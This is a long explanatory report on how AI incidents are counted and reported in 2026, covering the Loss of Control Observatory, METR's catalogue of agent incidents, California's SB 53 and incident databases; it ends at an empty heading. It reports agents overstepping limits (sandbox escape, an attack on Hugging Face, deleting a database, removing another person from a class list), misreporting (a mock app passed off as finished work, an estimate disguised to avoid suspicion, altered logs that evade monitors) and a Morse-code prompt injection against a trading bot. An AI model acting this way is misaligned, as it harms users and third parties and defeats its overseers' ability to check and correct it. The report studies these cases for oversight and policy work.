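The Observatory has kept counting cases since the study ended. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 cases for June 2026 and 306 for July, an increase the OECD's monitor called a "record surge".

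However, the study's last period, in late winter, had 319 incidents in 32 days, or 10.0 a day, while July had 306 in 31 days, or 9.9 a day. July may still have been the record calendar month, since the earlier period ran across two. But if the Observatory's method stayed the same, incidents were about as frequent in both periods, and July's count was nearly double June's because June was quiet. In July, OpenAI also admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which could have made users more alert to misbehaviour.

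In one recent case, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The user had not asked for this, and the agent could not put the other person back. Eastern Eye reports that most cases in the collection caused no significant harm, but that the Observatory rates a growing proportion as more severe.

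Most posts do not reveal the user's country, and the scoring form has fields for the model and the company but not the location. Researchers therefore can't use the collection to count incidents in the United States. The models are largely American, though, so a case will often involve an American developer even when the user lives abroad.

In The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), Tommy Shaffer Shane warns against assuming that such things won't happen in the real world, because "there is evidence that they already are". The posts are much stronger evidence for this claim than for any trend. Even if half of them were fake or mistaken, hundreds of real cases would remain.

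### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases by June 2026. It covers only cases where METR judges that an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, so cases where an agent misunderstood an instruction should not appear. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts up to 5 November 2026, gives no newer total.

The cases come from three sources:

| Source | Cases |
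|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Public documents | 24 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. One Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, accounts for 13. These counts are weak evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse than others, because a company that published nothing about its models' misbehaviour would contribute no public cases.

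METR rates each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Another Claude model then ranks the cases within each tier.

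Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes two cases from the METR report for which the catalogue was compiled. In one, an agent built a mock app and presented it as evidence that it had completed its task. In the other, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer it was supposed to estimate, then widened its margin of error so the result would not look "implausibly tight". Researchers examined the model's internal activity in the second case, which a user with a screenshot could not have done, and found patterns associated with "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

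Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR also marks the cases that came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning copies of an AI running without permission. It thinks keeping one running despite a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

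METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, as well as public cases with too little detail. It found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests but included only the most interesting. The total of 44 therefore depends heavily on what METR chose to include and cannot be used as a rate.

### Would routine monitoring have caught them?

No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied".

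But the catalogue can include only cases that somebody noticed, so it cannot show that no agent has successfully erased its traces. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. And the condition "if applied" is not always met, since OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The finding may also be out of date. Agents in that attack altered some records of their own actions, though only in small and obvious ways. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical to security. Later that month it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, after one of its employees and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system.

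### Where the two collections agree

The two collections describe much the same behaviour. An agent gets round an obstacle in a way the user would not have allowed, and sometimes gives a false account of what it did. Neither contains good evidence of long-term plotting. Secure AI Now notes that METR does not conclude that the agents have coherent long-term goals, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming.

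The two collections differ most in where their evidence comes from. The Observatory excludes tests and relies on what users choose to share. METR takes 18 of its cases from its own tests, for which it has the instructions and the transcript, but an agent may behave differently in a test than in real use. METR's separate scales also distinguish an agent that broke a rule openly from one that concealed a minor breach, which the Observatory's single score cannot do.

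Both collections are tiny compared with what the companies can see. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many of those episodes may be too minor for either collection, but the companies can check this in their logs.

Until they publish more, the two collections are most useful together. The report that CofounderGPT invented data rests on one annoyed user's post and would be easy to dismiss if it were the only such case. METR's case of an agent that passed off a mock app as finished work makes it easier to believe.

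## State laws that require reports from frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic can mostly decide which of the unusual incidents in their logs to make public. One exception is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of the most capable AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The term is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, according to the state office that receives the reports. New York and Illinois have similar laws.

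### Who has to report

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The law defines this as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need:

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years

Ten thousand such chips would take about four months, so only a few companies are likely to qualify. Fine-tuning after the main training run counts toward the total.

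Every frontier developer must report incidents, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained in its analysis of the bill. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as sending the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. Only these larger companies face a civil penalty for failing to report an incident. The attorney general enforces the penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

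The law does not require deployers, such as a hospital or software company that builds a product on someone else's frontier model, to report when the product fails.

### The four kinds of incident

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind | What has to happen | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Death or bodily injury |
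| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |

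A catastrophic risk must also come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The law requires a report if a loss of control or compromised weights injures even one person, though people often describe it as if every report required mass casualties. The statute does not define "loss of control", so the meaning of that term is harder to determine.

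A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, and most kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. For example, an AI agent that comes close to cutting off a hospital's power, and might try again, would not necessarily trigger the 24-hour deadline.

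### What the state learns

Reports can be very short. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could report the Hugging Face attack in a few sentences, stating that on 11 July agents in an internal test hid some of their actions from the developer and broke into another company's servers.

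That would leave out most of what an investigator needs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate.

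Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, gave no number. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local reported that Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

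The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027, a date also listed in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. A summary with no incidents could mean that none qualified, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to report incidents as the law requires.

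### Testing the definition

Three events show how the definition works. One is an invented robotaxi crash in which the driving software fails to recognise a pedestrian and the car kills her.

| Requirement | Hugging Face break-in | Replit deletion | Robotaxi crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Presumably | Possibly | Almost certainly not |
| Death or bodily injury | No | No | Yes |
| More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | No | No | No |
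| Deception of the developer | Probably | No | No |
| Outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | No | No |

The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only as deception, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In August, METR described altered records and disguised cheating, which showed that some had. However, the alterations were small, and the agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which bypasses a control but is not obviously deception.

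The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". But ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of particular programs, and Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exclusion. The exclusion does not apply to the other three kinds of incident, so a loss of control that injured someone during a test would be reportable.

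The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases what it could do wrong. The harm in July fell far short of 50 deaths, but that does not settle the matter, because the requirement concerns risk. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both in large numbers.

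Snow gave Cal OES's answer 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports. Those reports strengthened the case for treating the attack as reportable, though it remained open to dispute. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable as a general principle, but an attack by the developer's own models is not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

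If the attack did qualify, the 15-day deadline would have made little difference. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so it would have had until 4 August to report, but it told the public on 21 July. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A report on that would have been far more useful, because it would have been due about a month before the attack. But it would have been even harder then to show an increase in catastrophic risk. The definition is poorly suited to early warnings because a developer must establish how dangerous an event was before it has to report it.

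Anthropic's incidents show another gap. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at the company, told the August hearing that it had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models got into real organisations' systems while treating them as part of the exercise. This was a mistake rather than deception, and nobody was injured, so the incidents fit none of the four kinds. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also failed to cover an incident in May, uncovered by Reuters, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

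The Replit deletion happened in July 2025, before the law took effect, but the same failure today would probably not have to be reported either. Replit would have a duty to report only if it had trained a frontier model itself. If it had built its agent on another company's frontier model, that company would have the duty. The agent misled Jason Lemkin, but he was a user, and the law covers only deception of the developer. The agent deleted a production database, which is not bodily injury, and the database was worth far less than $1 billion.

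An agent can lie to thousands of customers without creating a reportable incident, as long as it does not deceive the company that made it. This rules out most of the Loss of Control Observatory's cases from users' posts.

The robotaxi crash meets the requirement of a death, but the driving software is not a frontier model because it is built for one job. A frontier model must be general-purpose as well as very large. If a company used a frontier model to drive a car, its lawyers could still argue that misjudging a pedestrian's position is an error rather than a loss of control. The federal crash order would require a report within five days either way.

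The deaths in the chatbot lawsuits raise the same question about a model that may well be covered. The developer of a frontier model may be able to switch it off or change it at any time, even if it has encouraged a user's suicide. These deaths would probably not count as "loss of control" if control means being able to stop the model, but many of them could count if it means getting the model to behave as intended.

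### New York, Illinois and Washington

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. The three test events would therefore raise the same difficulties under both laws, and neither closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

New York allows much less time: developers will have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident occurred, Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's. A shorter deadline gets the state involved sooner, but a company may still be working out what happened after three days. Because the 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident occurred, a company that takes two weeks to decide whether its agents were deceptive could report two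 days later and still be on time.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, defends their general approach. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring reports rather than imposing bans, but only if the reports contain information that governments don't already have.

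No general federal law requires frontier developers to report incidents, though vehicles and medical devices have their own federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would add incident reporting for advanced AI. Mission Local noted in September that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law.

Federal law could override (pre-empt) the state laws, but Congress has so far been reluctant to do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the federal government would need a court ruling or a new act of Congress to block SB 53.

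Some politicians who want strict rules also prefer federal ones. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed an earlier California bill, told Mission Local that federal regulation was the better way. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to follow them violates California law. In August, however, Snow told legislators that the federal government had yet to provide a national framework for catastrophic AI risk.

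### Confidential or public

Critical safety incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

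There are good reasons for some secrecy. A useful account of an escape explains which flaw the model exploited, and other companies may not have fixed that flaw yet. The account may also reveal training methods that a competitor could copy. Engineers will probably write less if they expect their words to appear in the press or in a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena, who want much wider reporting, accept that companies need clear assurances about confidential information, and suggest that some reports could be anonymous and aggregated.

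But they also argue that public discussion improved understanding of the Hugging Face attack. Within days, academics, bloggers and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were asking questions that officials might not have thought of. Companies that use the same software as the victim also need a warning, and a report kept in a state office's files does not warn them. KQED contrasts SB 53 with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose the breach.

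The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is stronger for voluntary reporting systems such as NASA's, because frontier developers are required to report. But the developer first judges whether an event meets a vague definition, and the prospect of publicity gives it a reason to decide that the event doesn't.

The anonymous annual summary is a weak compromise because the law covers so few companies. If Cal OES reviews only one incident in a year, a date and a short description might identify the developer, but without them the summary would contain little more than the incident count. NHTSA seems to have a better arrangement for crashes. It publishes individual reports with the company's name and withholds certain details. Cal OES could do the same for AI incidents and also delay publication until developers had fixed the flaws, although the legislature would have to change the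 law first.

### Plans to widen the law

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. It was probably more likely to cover the attack than SB 53 is, because it did not require deception if a model acted on its own initiative. But an incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same objection as it can under SB 53.

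In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026).

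The resulting proposals came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. These are recommendations, so the reporting duty will stay as it is until the legislature acts.

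To reliably cover an event like the July attack, a new definition would have to drop the requirement that a loss of control cause injury. Arnold and Llerena go further and propose basing the duty to report on whether an event would change what the government or the public knows about the risks, for example because it was unexpected, showed advanced hacking or biological abilities, or exposed a security failure. Developers would have to report any loss of control or deception, but also other events that met this test.

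A wider reporting duty could bring in many more reports, since OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of unexpected episodes in September. If Cal OES received even a small share of these, it would need a way to find the urgent ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others (2026), describes this sorting as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

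To keep the workload manageable, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report the most severe incidents immediately and less urgent events in periodic batches. The immediate report would be a brief notice, with details to follow once the developer had the situation under control. Batch reporting would have suited Anthropic's three cases, which the company found by searching old logs, too late for a 24-hour warning to help anyone.

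*Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that lawmakers plan to take up the subject in 2027, including a duty to report losing control of AI agents. One lawmaker also wants the law to set a threshold of a single death. SB 53 already has that threshold for a loss of control. Lowering the 50-person figure in its definition of catastrophic risk would matter more, because it would also make the deception test easier to meet. An incident like the one in July would then only need to show an increased risk of a single death.

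## What the incident counts can and cannot show

Evidence on whether AI failures are becoming more common currently comes mostly from news reports, because California's first official summary is not due until January 2027. Citing the AI Incident Database, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. According to the security blog RockCyber, the 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. TechRound gives 346 for 2025, apparently from the same database.

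These figures count records, and any conclusions they support about harm depend on which events the editors chose to add and how much people used AI each year.

### Who labels the records

A total is not very informative until someone sorts the records by kind. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people can classify the same event differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that none of these taxonomies covers the whole database.

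At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, two human annotators classify each incident independently, others review their labels, and a random selection gets a further check. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page covers about 100 records. The annotators classified 72 of them as accidents and 4 as deliberate or expected. In 44 of the records, they could not tell whether the event had caused harm or only come close to causing it.

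That method is slow for a database that has issued more than 1,600 record numbers. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to label incidents from the reports. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows the model's labels for 988 records. The model labelled 416 of them, or 42 per cent, as intentional, compared with 4 per cent for CSET.

Part of the gap probably reflects a change in the collection, since CSET's records seem to be early ones and many of the scams came later. But the two taxonomies also ask different questions. CSET asks whether the system behaved roughly as someone responsible for it expected. MIT asks whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, which need not involve a human wrongdoer. The model named humans as the main cause of only 281 incidents and "other" causes for 8, so it must have blamed AI for at least 127 of the intentional ones:

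416 − 281 − 8 = 127

"Intentional" in the tracker's charts therefore does not mean "misuse".

### Ten incidents and two experts

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study that tested the tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately labelled ten incidents, using only the incident reports. The ten included at least one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels, and MIT scored eight language models against it.

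MIT used quadratic weighted kappa for ratings with a natural order. This measure has the same scale as the Observatory's agreement scores (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement) but gives much more weight to large disagreements than to small ones.

The two reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31 on severity of harm, compared with 0.56 on the level of legal risk under the EU's AI Act. A score of 0.31 means that their weighted disagreements came to 69 per cent of what chance would have produced, although both had the same documents and instructions. A chart of "severe" AI incidents depends on similar judgments of severity.

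Several models matched the agreed labels on severity better than the reviewers had matched each other. They also reached the reviewers' level of agreement on risk domain and cause. Legal risk was much harder to classify, and four of the eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero, which is worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time.

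MIT concludes that the method is viable, but ten incidents are weak evidence for that. Changing one label moves a model's exact-match score by ten percentage points, and a model that labels eight of the ten correctly could have a true accuracy from about 44 to 97 per cent. MIT also tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents whose errors it had seen before writing them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents.

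The comparison probably also favoured the models. MIT scored them against labels that two people had discussed, but calculated the human score by comparing two first attempts. The discussed labels should contain fewer errors than either person's first attempt. MIT plans a larger study that will hold some incidents back for testing.

People can agree much better on a concrete question, such as what somebody did in response to an incident, than on severity, which is partly a matter of opinion. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labeled the responses to incidents and reached an unweighted kappa of 0.76, but their agreement on one label, for protections against conflicts of interest, was only 0.17.

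### Four quarters of new records

The AI Incident Database publishes a roundup of its new records every three months:

| Quarter | New records |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

The last figure, 148 records, is 36 per cent higher than the one before. But 15 of those records come from the search of Kosovo's press that Atherton describes, and eight are robotaxi cases from before May. Without those 23, the total is 125 and the rise is 15 per cent.

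That correction also distorts the comparison, because in the previous quarter Atherton was already searching Balkan news for missed incidents. At least ten of that quarter's 109 records concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. Removing those ten as well leaves 99, and the rise goes back up to 26 per cent. None of the three percentages measures growth in harm, since all of them depend on what a small team had time to research. The nearly flat figures for the first three quarters are equally weak evidence that nothing was getting worse.

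Sorting records by the date of the event is better, but a year's count can take months to fill in. About 40 of the records added from May to July 2026 concern events in 2025, so the 2025 total was still growing in mid-2026. That may be why the AI Index and TechRound give different figures. Totals for older years can grow too, as Atherton found a 2020 event to add in the winter.

### How much of it is malfunction

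Atherton sorts the 148 records into ten groups by theme. The last column below is a rough sorting of each group by its incident titles:

| Group | Records | Misuse or malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Misuse |
| Political influence and false political media | 25 | Mostly misuse |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | Mostly malfunction |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Mostly malfunction |
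| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | Mostly misuse |
| Other fake media, privacy and identity | 12 | Mostly misuse |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 11 | Mixed |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Mixed |
| Policing, public services and similar decisions | 8 | Mixed |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Mostly neither |

The four misuse groups, mostly scams and fake media, have 76 records, or 51 per cent of the batch. The two groups that are mostly malfunction have 37, or 25 per cent. Adding the three mixed groups would bring that to 67, so malfunction accounts for between a quarter and just under half of the batch.

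The mixed groups need to be read case by case. The agent group includes the incident with Summer Yue's inbox and the Hugging Face break-in, along with a ransomware operation and phishing sites allegedly built with Google's Gemini. In another case, an attacker exploited a weakness in a trading bot linked to Grok, using a Morse code message to trick it into sending $200,000 in tokens. In the previous roundup, Atherton separated agents' workflow failures (seven records) from cyber misuse (five). The new roundup combines them, so the group totals cannot show whether agent failures increased.

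The chatbot group includes both people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an act of violence and people whose delusions it allegedly reinforced. The policing group includes the mistaken arrest of Robert Dillon and the alleged use of licence-plate data for private purposes by sheriff's deputies in Georgia. Atherton files a malfunction under political influence, in which Grok reportedly called a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake.

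Other counts are similar. The news site Cybernews classified 179 of TechRound's 346 incidents (52 per cent) as deepfakes. MIT finds that systems for generating video, voice or images account for about half of reported incidents.

MIT also reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell from 2021 to 2025. The number of these incidents may still have risen, if the total grew faster. For example, an increase from 60 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300 (invented numbers) would halve the share.

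### A share of the news

The OECD states on its monitor's front page that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news", although they seem to be getting more attention. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. The two statements may cover different periods, but neither supports the idea that incidents are growing faster than news coverage of AI.

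The number of news stories about AI is a poor denominator for incident counts, however. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 150 while AI stories rise from 1,000 to 2,000 because newspapers write more about share prices and product launches. The ratio of incidents to stories falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent, even though 50 per cent more people may have been hurt.

The monitor's headline total also includes hazards, many of which are only warnings. Of 17 entries that the OECD dated 4 or 5 December 2026, 11 were hazards. They included remarks by Bill Gates and the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and two entries on the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor classes some near misses as incidents and others as hazards. A romance scam in Taiwan stopped by bank staff was classed as an incident, but an alleged plan for a school attack in Argentina stopped by police was classed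 as a hazard.

Even the total fell from about 17,629 to about 17,048 in three days in mid-September 2026, perhaps because the software merged or reclassified entries. By early December it was about 19,660, an average gain of 25 to 33 entries a day depending on which September figure is the starting point, which is close to the higher of the OECD's two stated rates. Long-term charts are also harder to interpret because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match.

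### The missing denominator

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

A rise in the number of reported incidents could come from more use of AI, more incidents per use, or a larger share of incidents being reported. Published mileage shows how much robotaxis are used, but most AI products have no similar measure. The Loss of Control Observatory's fivefold rise also lacks one.

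*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looked at conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and tried to estimate how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, is a co-author.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
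|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

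The estimates suggest that each chatbot conversation became less likely to be harmful, but that the number of harmful conversations still rose because many more people were using chatbots. From the raw entries alone, chatbots would seem to have become far more dangerous in a year.

The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and rely on OpenAI's own figures for how often its models respond well. OpenAI took those figures from conversations it had chosen because they were challenging, so the 60 and 33 per cent are probably too high for ordinary use. The direction of the change would still be correct if the error were the same in both years. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59 per cent chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10 per cent chance that both rose, and a 32 per cent chance that the data are inconclusive.

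Researchers had less success with deepfake scams and cyberattacks, which they left unclassified. Nobody records how many people scammers target or how many attempts fail, so the largest group of incidents in the database is among the hardest to turn into a rate.

### One event, several records

The same event can be counted more than once. The Hugging Face break-in has at least ten entries in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database can also have several entries for one operation, such as Quantum AI, a fraud that has used fake endorsements to sell investments since about 2020. Atherton has been turning Incident 1236 into a central record for the fraud, but individual versions, such as one with a fake video of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, still have separate incident numbers.

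A single record can also cover thousands of victims. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, but it counts the same as one lawyer's faulty brief. One of the field's open problems, according to Sidhu and colleagues, is whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. The answer depends on whether the count is meant to measure faults or victims.

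### Counting only the United States

The method for producing a US figure differs by database. The OECD's website can filter entries by country, but it allows only 100 results per download. Mengesha and colleagues avoided this limit by downloading short periods and joining the files. Counting events then requires removing hazards and duplicates. Software assigns the country from at most three articles, so a sample of the country labels also needs checking.

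*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) used AIAAIC's country field to select events from 2024 marked "Global", when the repository held 905 entries. A filter for the United States would leave out entries with that label, so it could miss a worldwide failure of an American chatbot.

The AI Incident Database is the hardest of the three to search by country. CSET's labels cover only about 100 records, and they give the location as free text, so "United States" and "Palo Alto, CA" are separate values. A researcher would have to download the whole database and read the descriptions. Of the 18 records on physical systems in the latest roundup, about 15 describe incidents in the United States. Including incidents abroad that involved American developers adds one more, in which Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before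 the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Researchers can find such cases by searching the database's developer and deployer fields, if the sources named the company.

### What the databases miss

Companies do not notice all of their own failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Outsiders presumably notice fewer failures than the companies do.

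Some kinds of harm are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled the three databases and found 1,331 incidents involving children. It warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. Every account in the collection comes from an adult institution or intermediary, such as a journalist or a court, rather than from the child.

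*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the study could not determine whether the incident had no financial cost or the company had chosen not to disclose it. The comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

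Measuring how far two databases overlap would give a rough idea of what both miss. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one database had 60 American chatbot cases, another had 40, and 20 appeared in both, the estimated total would be:

60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two databases would hold 80 different cases between them, and about 40 more would be in neither. The method assumes that cases enter each database independently, but both draw on much the same press coverage. A famous case is likely to appear in both and an obscure one in neither, so the true total would probably be higher than 120.

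Insurers could offer a better denominator, because they know how many customers they cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database from public reports and their customers' private data. It also suggests that they work with AI developers to track how much each customer uses AI. For now, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that do not price it separately, so insurers would first have to work out which of their claims involve AI.

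## Causes of failure that recur across the records

Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* and found that neither has a basic field for an incident's cause. Better incident counts would therefore not explain why AI systems fail. Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". Researchers usually have to infer causes from press reports, while engineers, investigators and courts have better evidence about far fewer cases.

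### Goals, methods and failures

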